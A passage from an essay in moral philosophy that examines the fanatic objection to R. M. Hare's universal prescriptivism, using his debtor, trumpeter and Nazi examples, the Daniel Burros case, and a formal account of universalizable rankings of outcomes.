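# The fanatic objection to R. M. Hare's universal prescriptivism

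## What a moral judgement commits its speaker to in Hare's theory

According to universal prescriptivism, the theory of the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002), anyone who makes a moral judgement issues a prescription and must be ready to apply it to every relevantly similar case, including cases in which he is the one who suffers. Hare expected this requirement to be effective in moral argument, since few people go on endorsing a harsh rule once they see that it covers them. The fanatic does go on endorsing it. An example is a Nazi who agrees that he too should be killed if he turns out to be a Jew. He does not contradict himself, so it is unclear whether any argument remains that he would have to accept.

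How serious the fanatic objection is depends on what Hare thought a moral judgement involves. He attributed two logical features to moral judgements, prescriptivity and universalizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls the "twin pillars" of everything he wrote on the subject afterwards.

### Prescriptivity

Hare defined a judgement as prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, if necessary together with purely factual statements. For example, "A ought to do X" entails "Let A do X".

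Suppose a woman says, "I ought to ring my mother tonight." On Hare's account, she cannot mean this sincerely without caring whether she rings. Assenting to it means accepting "Let me ring her tonight". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting that requires an overriding desire to make the call, which amounts to an intention if she thinks she can carry it out. If she says that her brother ought to ring, she commits herself to wanting him to do so.

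Hare thought that moral judgements entail imperatives, but he never claimed that they are only imperatives. Most of them carry descriptive meaning too. Among people who agree on what makes a knife good, for example, "that's a good knife" tells the hearer that the knife is sharp. But Hare followed Hume in thinking that a person can accept any purely factual statement and want nothing in consequence, so the entailed imperative, rather than the descriptive meaning, has to explain how a moral judgement guides conduct.

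Conclusions can also be deduced from the imperative. The principle "Never repeat what a friend has told you in confidence", together with the fact that Tom is a friend and told you this in confidence, entails "Do not repeat this". Someone who accepts the principle and the fact but refuses the conclusion is inconsistent. If he cannot bring himself to accept the conclusion, and cannot dispute the fact, he has to drop or amend the principle. In nearly all his arguments against opponents, Hare looks for a consequence of the opponent's principle that the opponent will not accept, and argues that the principle must therefore be dropped or amended.

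The obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they sincerely think they ought to do. Hare at first replied that such a person either is psychologically unable to do it or uses "ought" in a weakened sense that does not prescribe. In a 1992 article he conceded that different things go wrong in different cases. Peter Geach raised a harder objection in 1965. "Lying is wrong" can follow "if", as in "if lying is wrong, so is getting your brother to lie", but a command cannot. If the judgement contained a command, its meaning would apparently have to change inside the conditional. Hare answered that the conditional works as a kind of rule that permits a step from one prescription to another. Philosophers still disagree about whether this type of answer can succeed.

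Neither objection helps with the fanatic. He does exactly what he says ought to be done, so he isn't weak-willed. Geach's point, if sound, is an objection to prescriptivism as an account of moral language, but the fanatic accepts that account and still keeps his ideal.

### Universalizability

A man who tells his neighbour, "It would be bad of you to lie to me," commits himself to the view that it would be bad of him to lie to the neighbour, unless he can point to some difference between the two cases. The fact that he would be the liar in one of them does not count. According to Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, whoever accepts that something ought to be done in a given situation must accept that it ought to be done in all relevantly similar situations, whichever person occupies which position in them. This requirement binds only the speaker. If I think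 that your having made a promise is a reason for you to keep it, I must count my own promises as reasons for me, but you may disagree with me about both.

The requirement rests on a point about value words in general, which Hare illustrated in his first book, *The Language of Morals* (1952), with two paintings. One is a replica of the other, and nobody knows which. A critic may say that they differ only in that one is signed, but he cannot say that they differ only in that one is good, because whether a thing is good depends on its other features. The same is true of "ought". Something about the situation must make the action the one to do, and the same judgement must apply wherever that feature recurs.

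So far this is little more than consistency in giving reasons, but Hare also held that a moral reason may not mention any individual, whether a person or a country. In *Freedom and Reason*, he illustrates this with the English law against marrying a sibling. "It is illegal to marry your sister" is tacitly a statement about England, so a lawyer who says it is not committed to any view about what is illegal in another country, even one that resembles England in all other respects. But someone who says, as a moral judgement, that one *ought* not to marry one's sister is making a judgement about siblings everywhere.

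Coetzee discusses another of Hare's cases, in which the British chancellor defends a squeeze on the economy by saying that it improved Great Britain's balance of payments. If the chancellor thinks this is a reason for any country in Great Britain's position, the name is only shorthand for a description that he could in principle write out. If he thinks it is a reason because the country is Great Britain, and would not accept it from a foreign chancellor in the same position, then his "ought" is not a moral "ought" in Hare's theory.

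Coetzee objects that consistency does not require moral principles to avoid naming individuals. A patriot who holds that people should do whatever benefits Great Britain, because it is Great Britain, can apply his principle consistently. Hare can exclude it only by appealing to the meaning of the word "moral". Nor does the restriction distinguish moral principles from others, since "one ought always to plant ericas in acid soil" names no individual and is only gardening advice. The criticism seems right, but it matters little to the dispute over the fanatic. The restriction only prevents the patriot from calling his principle moral, and it does not exclude the fanatic's principle, which contains no names.

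### Universal is not the same as general

A principle that names no individuals can still be very narrow. Hare distinguished two contrasts that people confuse when they talk of general principles. "Universal" contrasts with "singular", and a principle is one or the other depending on whether it refers to individuals. "General" contrasts with "specific", which is a matter of degree. "Always give true evidence" is more specific than "Always tell the truth", since it covers only witnesses, but more general than "Always give true evidence on oath". All three are equally universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hare's clarity on this point his most important indisputable contribution.

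With this distinction, Hare can answer the common complaint that universal principles must be crude rules that ignore circumstances. A person may write as many exceptions into a principle as he likes, provided he states them in terms of universal properties, which he can describe without naming anyone.

The ban on names keeps out little. A creditor who wants an exemption for himself can look for a description that fits nobody else, and a racist can put skin colour into his principle. Hare used the same thought to explain why the Nazis cared so much about a supposed special element in German blood. They meant to treat other peoples as they would not treat Germans, needed a difference to justify this, and invented one because they had none. Biologists can refute a Nazi who relies on the invented difference. But one who says outright that being a Jew is ground enough for death has given a reason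 that is universal in form, and Hare himself said that people with scandalous views pass this stage easily. The real test is that the speaker has to *prescribe* the universal principle, and so has to want people to act on it in every case it covers, including his own.

### Freedom and reason

Hare wanted to keep two convictions that seem to conflict. One is that each person has to answer moral questions for himself, and that no collection of facts can compel him to a particular answer. The other is that answering them is a rational activity, in which it matters what one says and a bad answer can fail. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and Reason*, presented the rival theories of his day as each giving up one of these convictions. The emotivists, who took moral judgements to express feelings and influence the feelings of others, gave up rationality to save freedom. The naturalists, who took moral words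 to describe matters of fact, did the opposite. If "wrong" just means something like "harmful", then anyone who admits that an act is harmful has to accept that it is wrong.

Hare uses prescriptivity to explain why people are free to form their own moral judgements. In *The Language of Morals* he had stated that no imperative follows from purely factual premises, and since an "ought" entails an imperative, no "ought" follows from them either. He meant universalizability to explain how people can reason about those judgements. Nobody can force a man to judge that debtors belong in prison, but if he does, he commits himself to judgements about many other cases, and an opponent can ask whether he accepts them all.

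Hare knew that this arrangement leaves a gap. The opponent's question has force only if there is some consequence that the man cannot bring himself to prescribe, and what he can bring himself to prescribe depends on what he wants. Hare located the freedom in the title of *Freedom and Reason* in the logical possibility of wanting anything whatever, and he remarked at once that this lets the fanatic through. A more careful statement of universalizability would not have excluded the fanatic, because he uses the same freedom that Hare had set out to protect.

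Hare might have closed the gap by putting more into universalizability. If he had read it as the demand that everyone treat other people's interests as equal to their own, for instance, it would have condemned the Nazi straight away. But in his chapter on moral principles, Hare (1963) separates a logical thesis of universalizability from a moral one and argues that the moral thesis does not follow from the logical one. He claims only the logical thesis, and says that nothing substantially moral follows from it. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978), a Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, quotes his reason in its notes. Hare wrote that because universalizability has great power in moral argument, he had to make clear that it is "no more than a logical thesis". Otherwise critics would object that he had smuggled in a moral principle under the guise of logic.

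If the rule for moral argument already contained the principle that everyone's interests count equally, a Nazi could reject the rule along with the principle, and the argument would persuade only those who already agreed with its conclusion. A rule that belongs to the meaning of "ought" binds everyone who uses the word, including the Nazi. But because Hare's rule has no moral content, it cannot exclude any moral view by itself. An argument can exclude a view only by also relying on something else, chiefly the speaker's own aversions.

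### Interests and ideals

Most people do not want to starve or go to prison. Hare calls such wants "interests", meaning what a person wants, or would want, for himself. If moral questions concerned only interests, an argument from universalizability could appeal to wants that nearly everyone has.

People also have ideals, which in Hare's use are views about how people or the world should be that someone holds independently of anyone's interests. The view that debtors deserve a hard time would be an ideal if a man held it for its own sake and not because harsh treatment gets debts paid. Ideals need not be harsh. Hare's central example in *Freedom and Reason* was St Francis, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, “Ideals”*, a summary of a book by Hare's son. Hare kept ideals within ethics even though some are dangerous. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963)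 says that morality in the broad sense covers both pursuing ideals and reconciling interests. The problem he took up in that chapter was what to say to people who trample on the interests of others in pursuit of an ideal.

Hare uses "fanatic" as a technical term for someone who puts an ideal above everyone's interests, including his own, and universalizes it consistently. Strong feeling or cruelty is not enough to make someone a fanatic in this sense. A Nazi who would protest if the police came for him because his own grandparents turned out to be Jews is inconsistent, so Hare's argument succeeds against him. This account assumes that one can tell interests from ideals.

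### Three books

Hare's estimate of how much his two features could achieve rose over thirty years, and the fanatic's place in his theory changed with it. *The Language of Morals* (1952) gave his analysis of moral words. In that book, and in a paper on universalizability a few years later, Hare stressed personal responsibility. A person deciding what to do, he held, often decides on a principle and does not simply apply one he already has. Coetzee argues that this early theory admits a form of subjectivism, and it is hard to see what in it would have counted against a man who knowingly decided on a terrible principle.

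*Freedom and Reason* (1963) turned the analysis into a method of argument modelled on the Golden Rule, the precept that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated. In the book Hare introduces the fanatic and admits that the method does not work against him. In the 1970s Hare tried to strengthen the argument by treating an ideal as one more preference to be weighed with everyone else's.

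By the time of *Moral Thinking* (1981), which he offered as a continuation of the two earlier books, Hare believed that anyone who makes moral judgements and reasons properly about them will arrive at preference utilitarianism, which tells people to satisfy preferences as fully as possible, whoever has them. Only the amoralist, who makes no moral judgements, would escape the argument. The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* says that Hare "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic". The supposed truth is that nobody fully knows what another person prefers without coming to have an equally strong preference about what should happen to himself in that person's place. Coetzee points out that this is a departure. Until then Hare had claimed to draw everything he needed from the logic of the moral words, but the new premise concerns what it is to know another person's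 preferences.

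## The creditor and the trumpeter: how Hare argues from role reversal

Universalizability alone excludes no moral view, so Hare had to show how an argument that relied on it could still change someone's mind. In his main example in *Freedom and Reason*, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to collect their debts by imprisoning their debtors. A does not pay, and B wonders what to do about him.

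If B makes no moral claim and simply resolves to have A locked up, his critics may have no answer to him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, because he has only formed an intention about one man. Hare's argument begins when B tries to justify himself by saying that he ought to have A imprisoned for not paying.

1. B judges that he ought to put A into prison for not paying.
2. By universalizability, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay.
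3. C is in that position, because B owes him money and does not pay.
4. B must therefore accept "C ought to put me into prison".
5. By prescriptivity, he must also accept "Let C put me into prison".
6. B does not accept this, since he does not want to go to prison.
7. So B cannot consistently go on judging that he ought to put A into prison.

Like most of Hare's arguments, this one works by rejection, since B has to give up a principle because he cannot accept one of its consequences. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, quotes Hare's description of the result, in which we are able "to reject an evaluative proposition" but do not arrive at an evaluative conclusion.

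B must therefore give up the judgement that he ought to imprison A, but Hare has not proved that he ought *not* to. B may say that it is morally indifferent whether A goes to prison, or decline to make any moral judgement about it. He may even send A to prison, as long as he stops claiming that he ought to. But Hare holds that someone who judges other people freely and makes no judgement about himself must either state a principle that separates the cases or admit that his judgements are not moral ones.

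### What the argument needs

Hare thought this kind of argument needs four ingredients: the logic of "ought", the facts of the case, the inclinations of the person judging, and some imagination. B can try to escape the argument by withholding any of them.

B might begin with the logic, using "ought" to prescribe but refusing to universalize it. He can then say that he ought to imprison A and deny that C ought to imprison him. Hare replies that B is no longer offering a moral justification, so B and his critics have no moral disagreement. Suppose instead that B universalizes his "ought" but does not prescribe anything by it. He can then agree that C ought to imprison him and still say, "Let C not do it." But for the same reason, his judgement about A no longer entails "Let me put A into prison", so it is irrelevant to his choice. In both cases, Hare says, B has withdrawn from the discussion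 he seemed to be having.

Alasdair MacIntyre denied that all moral judgements are universalizable. One of his examples, which Lemasters discusses, is a man who says that he ought to take no part in war but that he cannot condemn responsible people who do. This man refuses on moral grounds to legislate for others, and it seems arbitrary to deny that his judgement is a moral one. Don Locke answered a similar example by pointing out that a person can think an action wrong without blaming whoever does it. Even if MacIntyre is right, his example is of little use to B, because the pacifist is stricter with himself than with other people, while B wants a rule that he can use against A but that C cannot use against him.

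Hare expected most people in B's position to appeal to the facts instead. B might say that A gambled the money away, whereas he fell ill and could not work. If this is true, and B thinks it matters, then C's case against B differs from B's case against A, and B can accept imprisonment for gamblers without accepting it for himself.

Hare answers that the two actual cases need not be alike. We need only describe a hypothetical case exactly like the one between A and B, except that B is the debtor who gambled. B then has to say whether he accepts imprisonment in that case too. He may cite any difference he likes, so long as it is a universal property and he still counts it when the roles are reversed. This rules out most special pleading, because people usually choose excuses that favour themselves, but it doesn't rule out a difference that B would honestly accept in either role.

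### A creditor who owes nothing

The same move allows Hare to leave C out of the story. If B has no debts, he has no creditor to imprison him, and "Let C put me into prison" no longer follows. But B's principle covers possible cases as well as actual ones, so it still commits him to prescribing that his creditor put him into prison if he is ever in A's situation. He probably can't honestly accept this either.

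B may object that the second case is only imaginary. Coetzee gives the reply Hare needs, which is that whether a case is actual or hypothetical makes no moral difference. Two cases may share all their universal properties even if only one ever happens, and someone who judges them differently cannot cite a difference in those properties as his reason.

Leaving C out also shows that Hare is not making a threat. In the original story, B might let A off because he fears that C would follow his example if he were harsh. Hare's argument does not depend on this fear, and it works just as well if C is forgiving or does not exist. Hare requires B to disregard the fact that he happens to be the creditor, but not the inclinations that people have in such situations. B must give weight to A's inclinations as if they were his own, and for Hare this turns self-interested calculation into moral reasoning.

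A rich man who has never owed anything can easily say, "Put me in prison too, if I ever default." He risks nothing by saying it, and he may hardly have thought about what it means. Hare conceded that a creditor is more likely to take a fanatical position when his own role as debtor is merely hypothetical. His remedy was to ask the creditor to imagine himself in the debtor's place, hoping he would see that he could not sincerely prescribe for himself what he had been prescribing. This may fail because people differ in their powers of imagination, and even a man who pictures the prison vividly may give the same answer.

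It is also unclear what B should imagine. If he actually owes money to C, the argument relies on his existing dread of what C may do to him, but if he owes nothing, it relies on the aversion he would have in A's place. Coetzee points out that Hare does not make clear whether B should keep his own desires when he imagines being in that place or consider only A's. This hardly matters in the debtor case, because A and B both hate the idea of prison, but in Hare's next example the two people want different things.

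### The trumpeter and his neighbour

In chapter 7 of *Freedom and Reason*, a man likes to play jazz on the trumpet, and his neighbour likes to listen to classical records. The trumpeter asks himself whether he ought to play while the neighbour is at home.

If the trumpeter reasons as B did, he imagines himself in his neighbour's place but keeps his own tastes. Classical records bore him beyond endurance, so if he were at home listening to them, he would be pleased to hear somebody start playing a trumpet next door. He can therefore happily prescribe that people should play trumpets next door to people who are listening to classical records, whichever of the two he is, even though his playing still ruins the neighbour's evening. Bernard Shaw had the same difficulty in mind when he advised people not to do to others as they would have others do to them, because "their tastes may not be the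 same". *Logic Fact and representation* cites this remark in a note on the Golden Rule.

Hare concluded that the trumpeter must imagine having the neighbour's likes and dislikes as well as being in his place. This gives two different tests. In the *reversal test*, you ask whether you still accept the prescription for a case in which it harms you. In the *exchange test*, you imagine being in the other person's place with that person's desires instead of your own.

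The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose A is homeless in January and would be glad of a cell. B, who dreads prison, rejects his own imprisonment in the reversal test and so has to withdraw his judgement about A. But if he imagines being in prison with A's desires, he finds nothing to object to.

Hare can defend the exchange test by appealing to universalizability. The neighbour's dislike of jazz is a universal property of the situation, since one can describe it without saying who he is. A trumpeter who imagines himself next door but keeps his love of jazz has therefore changed the case. In a later formulation, which Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*, Hare states explicitly that if I say I ought to do something to a person, I must accept that others ought to do it to me in exactly that person's situation, with the same personal characteristics and "the same motivational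 states".

Once the trumpeter has imagined being someone who dislikes jazz, he has to consider a wider principle, that people should disregard the likes and dislikes of others. Hare expects him to reject it, because it would allow other people to disregard his own. The trumpeter then has to give up only the view that he ought to disregard the neighbour's interests entirely, and he can still think it is sometimes all right to play when the neighbour is in. Hare thinks the two will agree on a fair division of the time.

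The creditor had to give up his claim altogether, but the trumpeter only gives up some of his playing. Coetzee asks what in the argument requires this compromise, and answers that Hare tacitly assumes the trumpeter will balance the neighbour's desires against his own, as a prudent person balances two of his own conflicting desires. If many people are affected, Hare also needs a way to add their desires together.

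Universalizability probably cannot supply this balancing. Gale argues that it requires us only to treat like cases alike. Someone may give one party's interests more weight than the other's, as long as he does so in every similar case. The trumpeter might hold, for example, that the wishes of people who make music always come before those of people who listen to it. Hare would ask whether he accepts this for a case where he is a listener who cannot bear jazz. He will probably say no. But if he says yes, he has applied his principle consistently, and Hare cannot accuse him of a logical mistake.

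### What I say and what I would say

Hare warned in *Freedom and Reason* (around p. 108) that it is easy to put the question about the reversed case wrongly. We should ask B what he *does* say, now and in his own person, about a case in which he is the debtor, not what he *would* say if he were the debtor.

The answers can differ. A man on his way to a party may tell his friends not to give him his car keys at midnight, however much he begs for them. He can tell them that at midnight he would say to hand over the keys, while saying now that they should keep them. He does not contradict himself, because he is predicting one prescription and issuing another.

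B could use this difference to escape the argument. If we ask him what he would say as a debtor, he can admit that he would beg for mercy, but add that an opinion he would hold only in other circumstances has nothing to do with how he should treat A. To show that B is inconsistent, Hare needs two judgements that B holds at the same time. The first is that he ought to imprison A, and the second must be his present refusal to prescribe his own imprisonment if their roles were reversed.

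B's dislike of prison matters because it prevents him from sincerely accepting a prescription that his moral judgement entails, so he cannot sincerely accept the judgement either. Hare added that he was not deriving an "ought" from the dislike itself. It would be a bad argument to say that B does not want C to imprison him and therefore ought not to imprison A.

The warning is easy to apply to the debtor, who already hates the thought of prison. It is harder to combine with the exchange test. The trumpeter has to describe the reversed case as one in which he hates jazz, as his neighbour does, but he has to prescribe for it as the man he is now, who loves jazz. An accurate description of someone's dislike does not by itself make anyone want to spare him.

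Most people do have such a wish when they imagine that the dislike will be their own. A jazz lover who learned that he would come to hate the trumpet next year would probably want some quiet next year. Coetzee observes that Hare relies on this, since he supposes that the trumpeter cares about the interests he imagines himself having. On Coetzee's reading, the trumpeter has not reversed roles until he has acquired a desire as strong as the neighbour's. But Coetzee also notes that putting yourself in another person's position does not explain why that person's desire should take precedence over other things you may want for the same case. Someone might fully imagine the neighbour's irritation and still prescribe that the music should go on even if the irritation were his own.

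### The premise that depends on B

If Hare is right about the meaning of "ought", B's judgement about A commits him to "Let C put me into prison", because universalizability and prescriptivity belong to the logic of the word. The argument also requires that B be in the same position relative to C as A is to B, but this can be a supposed case rather than an actual one. The remaining premise is that B is unwilling to go to prison. This is a contingent truth about B's psychology, and neither the meaning of "ought" nor the facts about the debt guarantee it.

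Coetzee shows that the premise has to be stronger than Hare's presentation suggests. B must not only dislike prison but want to stay out of it more than he wants to see A punished. Logic only rules out keeping his judgement while refusing the prescription that follows from it. He can restore consistency by giving up the judgement, as Hare expects, or equally well by accepting the prescription.

In a passage from *Freedom and Reason* that Gale quotes, Hare openly says that the substance of a utilitarian's moral judgements comes from the "inclinations and interests that people actually have", together with the formal requirement that their prescriptions be universalizable. He still thought the method was "an immensely powerful engine for producing moral agreement", because people's inclinations about the important matters of life tend to be the same. He remarked, for example, that very few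 people like being starved or run over by motor-cars.

That is a generalization about most people, and it permits exceptions. Hare held that a man who loathes imprisonment more than anything else cannot sincerely say, "Let C put me into prison." The same man could say it if his inclinations changed, and they could change without contradiction. Suppose B comes to care more about punishing defaulters than about his own liberty. He accepts every step of Hare's argument, from the judgement about A to the prescription about himself, and tells C to have him imprisoned. He still thinks that A belongs in prison, and Hare's argument has given him no reason to change his mind.

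## The Nazi who accepts that he too should be killed

In "Toleration and Fanaticism", chapter 9 of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare has a liberal argue with a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews. Nobody in 1963 could dismiss this opponent as easily as the creditor who would rather go to prison than see defaulters go free. Few readers would have worried if that creditor, who is hard to take seriously, were the only person able to resist Hare's argument.

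The Nazi of chapter 9 acts on an ideal rather than for personal gain. He thinks a world without Jews would be better, whoever's interests suffer in bringing it about, and he makes no exception for himself should he turn out to be a Jew. If he supported the persecution because he wanted his Jewish neighbour's shop, Hare could treat him like the creditor B, by asking whether others may take *his* shop on the same grounds. Benn, in the obituary *R.M. Hare (1919-2002)*, traces the problem to Hare's decisions of principle, which only universalizability constrains.

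### The liberal and the fanatic

Hare's liberal has ideals too, and may, for example, admire an austere life and try to lead one. He is a liberal because he gives other people's ideals and interests the same consideration as his own, so he does not force austerity on neighbours who would hate it. Hare denies that this makes him half-hearted about his ideals. If the liberal thinks that a good society considers everyone's ideals equally, or that a variety of ideals is good in itself, he is following his own ideal when he lets other people pursue theirs. He stops tolerating people's pursuit of an ideal when they pursue it in a way that harms others, and then wants a fair settlement, as he would between people whose interests conflict.

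The fanatic does not want to compromise, but he prescribes universally just as the liberal does, so universalizability favours neither of them. He can reply that the liberal also puts an ideal, equal consideration, above the ideals of people who reject it. They still differ greatly, since the liberal gives some weight to the Nazi's interests and the Nazi gives none to the interests of the Jews. But this difference counts in the liberal's favour only if one already accepts that everyone's interests matter, which is a moral view and not a rule of logic.

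Some of Hare's early critics concentrated on this part of the book. Berki (1974), in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, describes *Freedom and Reason* as a mixture of formal and substantive moral arguments, plausible but at times exasperating, and criticizes the substantive ideas. Pateman (1975), in *Liberals, fanatics and moral philosophers*, came to the book, and to chapter 9 in particular, through work on a study of tolerance. The contrast between liberal and fanatic is a natural target because most readers will side with the liberal at once and may think Hare's logic led them to a preference they already had.

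### The forged proof

On pages 170–171 Hare asks how the Nazi would react to news about his own descent. Suppose we tell him that his real parents were both Jews, and that his wife's were too, and we produce evidence that looks conclusive. Hare says the Nazi can logically reply that he and his whole family should then go to Buchenwald, the concentration camp, but asks whether he is at all likely to. We then admit that we forged the evidence and ask him whether, now that he has really faced the possibility, he still thinks as he used to about exterminating Jews.

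For at least a few minutes, the Nazi believes he is one of the people he wants dead. He therefore doesn't need a vivid imagination to consider the reversed case, and he cannot treat it as merely hypothetical, as the creditor who owes nothing can.

Hare is also right to wait until the Nazi knows the truth before asking his main question. He needs the Nazi's present judgement, not a report of what the Nazi would say if he were a Jew.

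This is a reversal test because the Nazi keeps his own desires throughout, including his hatred of Jews. Keeping them makes little difference here, since he and his victims both want to live.

Suppose the Nazi turns pale and begs for his children's lives. Hare would like to conclude that he never fully accepted his principle. But the Nazi can plead psychological inability, an excuse Hare allowed the weak-willed. A soldier who runs away under fire may still think that soldiers ought to hold their ground, and the Nazi may say that he likewise lost his nerve and has now recovered it.

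Hare can reply that the recovered judgement is easy to hold again because the danger has passed. This is a fair suspicion, but it does not show that a man judges better when terrified than when calm. If the Nazi does renounce his ideal after the trick, he may have understood something he had overlooked, or he may simply be shaken. His change of mind would be a correction only in the first case, and we cannot tell from the trick which it was.

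### Hare's concession

If the Nazi asks to be sent to Buchenwald, and repeats his view once he knows about the forgery, Hare admits that he cannot refute him. The Nazi accepts everything his principle entails, so Hare has no inconsistency to expose.

Yet Hare had written in the same chapter that it would be a "scandal" if nobody could argue against a person who tramples on other people's interests in pursuit of his ideals. He could fairly say that he had arguments against most such people, because some hold false beliefs about their victims, some would make an exception of themselves, and some have never imagined what they are recommending.

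Against a true fanatic, however, Hare's argument is weaker than it may appear. Its decisive premise comes from the opponent's own aversions, and in the fanatic's case that premise is false, so the fanatic is not stubbornly resisting a sound argument. Someone who argues instead from a moral premise of his own, such as that killing innocent people is wrong, still has an argument when his opponent refuses to listen.

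Hare answered that there are very few such people. He made this claim in *Freedom and Reason* and again in the 1966 paper "Peace". He admitted that many people hold fanatical opinions, but believed that hardly any of them would keep those opinions if they thought clearly and knew the facts.

Hare had seen more cruelty than most philosophers. The Japanese took him prisoner when Singapore fell in February 1942, and he spent eight months in the jungle labouring on the railway from Siam to Burma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he rarely mentioned this except when critics supposed that an Oxford fellow must have led a sheltered life. Still, the claim is about how people in general would think under conditions they seldom meet, and one man's experience is weak evidence for it.

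Some of what historians know about real Nazis agrees with it. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Robert Jay Lifton reports that Ella Lingens-Reiner, a physician who survived the camps, pointed to the chimneys and asked the camp doctor Fritz Klein how he reconciled them with his Hippocratic oath. Klein replied that he was a doctor and wanted to preserve life, that out of respect for human life he would remove a gangrenous appendix from a diseased body, and that the Jews were such an appendix.

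Klein defends the killing as a treatment that protects somebody's life and health, not as something good in itself, and his claim is false. On Hare's account he is therefore not yet a fanatic, because one can still argue with him about the facts. But the facts probably would not have changed his mind. His comparison with a gangrenous appendix is hardly a diagnosis that he could test and withdraw, and he may have used medical language to justify a hatred that did not depend on it. If so, correcting his false belief would have revealed his ideal without weakening it.

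Lifton also reports that many of the killers felt guilt in their dreams, and some dreamed of punishment or retribution. The regime responded by looking for a more "surgical" method of killing. Hare could take this as evidence that few people can look steadily at what such an ideal involves. But many of these men had looked at it and kept killing, so their distress did not lead them to the conclusion Hare expected.

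### Daniel Burros

One documented case comes fairly close to Hare's trick. In 1965 Daniel Burros, aged 28, was the Grand Dragon, or state leader, of the Ku Klux Klan in New York. He had been national secretary of the American Nazi Party, and he published a paper that referred to Hitler as the "sacred leader", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Leader of K.K.K. and American Nazi Party Revealed to Be a Jew*. On 29 October he had breakfast in Queens with John McCandlish Phillips, a *New York Times* reporter, and gloated to him that the purge of Jews in the United States would be far more violent than the German one, as West Side Spirit's *Old Smoke* (2015) recounts.

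Burros was a Jew. The *Times* ran the story on its front page two days later, under the headline "State Klan Leader Hides Secret of Jewish Origin" (quoted in The Forward's obituary of Phillips, *N.Y. Times Reporter Who Wrote of Jewish Klansman Daniel Burros Dies*). That morning, after learning of the article, Burros shot himself in front of three witnesses, police told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (*Leader of K.K.K. and American Nazis Exposed as Jew Commits Suicide*).

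Burros differs in an important way from Hare's Nazi, the man who says, "All right, then I must die too," because Burros already knew he was Jewish when the newspaper reported it. He had gone to Hebrew school and had his bar mitzvah in March 1950 (Bush 2016, *The Jewish Klansman*). On 31 October, his comrades and everyone else found out too.

His death therefore has several possible explanations. He may have applied his principle to himself, as a consistent fanatic would, or he may have acted out of shame or fear of what other Nazis would do to him. Bush adds that the army had dismissed him for a personality disorder, so he may not have been the clear-headed person Hare had in mind. He also killed himself only after a newspaper exposed him, which is odd if he really accepted that Jews, himself included, should die. For years he seems to have exempted himself in practice from the fate he wished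 on other Jews, and in that respect he resembles the inconsistent Nazi whom Hare can answer.

The years before Burros's death are better evidence than the death itself. Hare expected a Nazi who had to regard himself as a Jew to reconsider exterminating Jews. Burros had to regard himself as a Jew throughout those years, yet he kept looking forward to a purge. This is slight evidence against Hare's expectation and almost none against the claim that true fanatics are rare, since Burros was one man among millions and may not have been a true fanatic.

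### What changes when two people trade places

Whether fanatics are common or rare, one can state exactly what universalizability asks of them.

An outcome's *pattern* is the fullest description of it that uses no names. It covers how many people there are, what each of them is like, and what happens to each. If two people traded places completely, each taking over the other's ancestry, character, desires and fate, the result would be a different outcome with the same pattern, because different individuals would fill the same roles.

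Write *x* for an outcome and *s(x)* for the outcome that results from *x* when people trade places in some way *s*. A ranking of outcomes meets the requirement of universalizability if, for every outcome *x* and every exchange of places *s*,

*x* and *s(x)* rank equally.

Suppose someone ranks outcomes by their patterns alone, and so only by universal properties. Since *x* and *s(x)* have the same pattern, he has to rank them equally. His ranking therefore meets the requirement *whatever order he puts the patterns in*.

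A case with two people shows how much freedom this leaves. Karl is a Nazi and David is his neighbour. Either Karl or David, but not both, has Jewish ancestors. Both may live, both may die, or only the one with Jewish ancestors may die. Since either man could be the one with Jewish ancestors, there are six possible outcomes. Leaving ties aside, a person with unconstrained preferences could rank them in 720 ways.

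Universalizability rules out all 720, because Karl must be indifferent between the outcome in which David has the Jewish ancestors and dies and the one in which Karl has them and dies, and likewise for the other two patterns. He can then rank the three patterns in six ways, all of which meet the requirement. Two of these rankings put "both live" at the top, two put "the one with Jewish ancestors dies" at the top, and two put "both die" at the top. The requirement removes every preference for one man over the other as such, but it gives Karl no reason to prefer life to death for either of them.

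The table applies the same test to a few ends that Karl might have.

| Karl's end | When people or countries trade places | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That I rule | Karl prefers the outcome in which he rules to the same outcome with David in his place | Fails |
| That Germany dominate Europe | Karl objects if France has all of Germany's qualities and its dominant position | Fails |
| That the person with the strongest will rule | Karl is indifferent to who that person is | Passes |
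| That nobody with a certain ancestry live | Karl is indifferent to who has the ancestry, even if he has it himself | Passes, if he can describe the ancestry without names |
| That everyone suffer as much as possible | Karl is indifferent to who is who | Passes |
| That people's desires be satisfied as fully as possible | Karl is indifferent to who is who | Passes |

Karl need not give up an end that cannot be universalized. He may go on wanting to rule, as B may want to lock up his debtor, provided he does not claim that he *ought* to rule. To make that claim, he has to base it on a description that fits him and accept the same claim for anyone else who fits it. By saying that the strongest will should rule, he commits himself to obeying David if David's will proves stronger.

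Karl might instead say that everybody ought to seek power for himself. This principle is universal in form because it names no one, though it gives each person a different goal and does not rank outcomes in a single order. But because "ought" is prescriptive, Karl would have to want David to seek power over him, and few ambitious men want their rivals to do that.

Karl's wish to go on living is also a wish about one particular person, so it would fail the test as a moral principle. Hare's argument still depends on it, because Karl can sincerely prescribe the killing for every case only if his ideal is stronger than this wish. He can be afraid without contradicting himself, just as a man may dread an operation he has decided to have.

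This requirement applies to final ends generally as it does to Karl's. It prevents final ends that essentially concern a named individual from counting as moral ends, but any end that can be stated in universal terms meets it, however cruel or pointless.

### Can a racial ideal do without names?

"Jew" and "German" look like general terms, but their definitions seem to include proper names. A German is someone who belongs in some way to Germany, which is an individual country. The Nazi state defined Jews by descent. A decree supplementing the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 counted people as Jews if at least three of their grandparents were Jewish, and counted grandparents as Jewish if they had belonged to the Jewish religious community. That community is a historical body with its own founders and places, and one would normally identify it by name.

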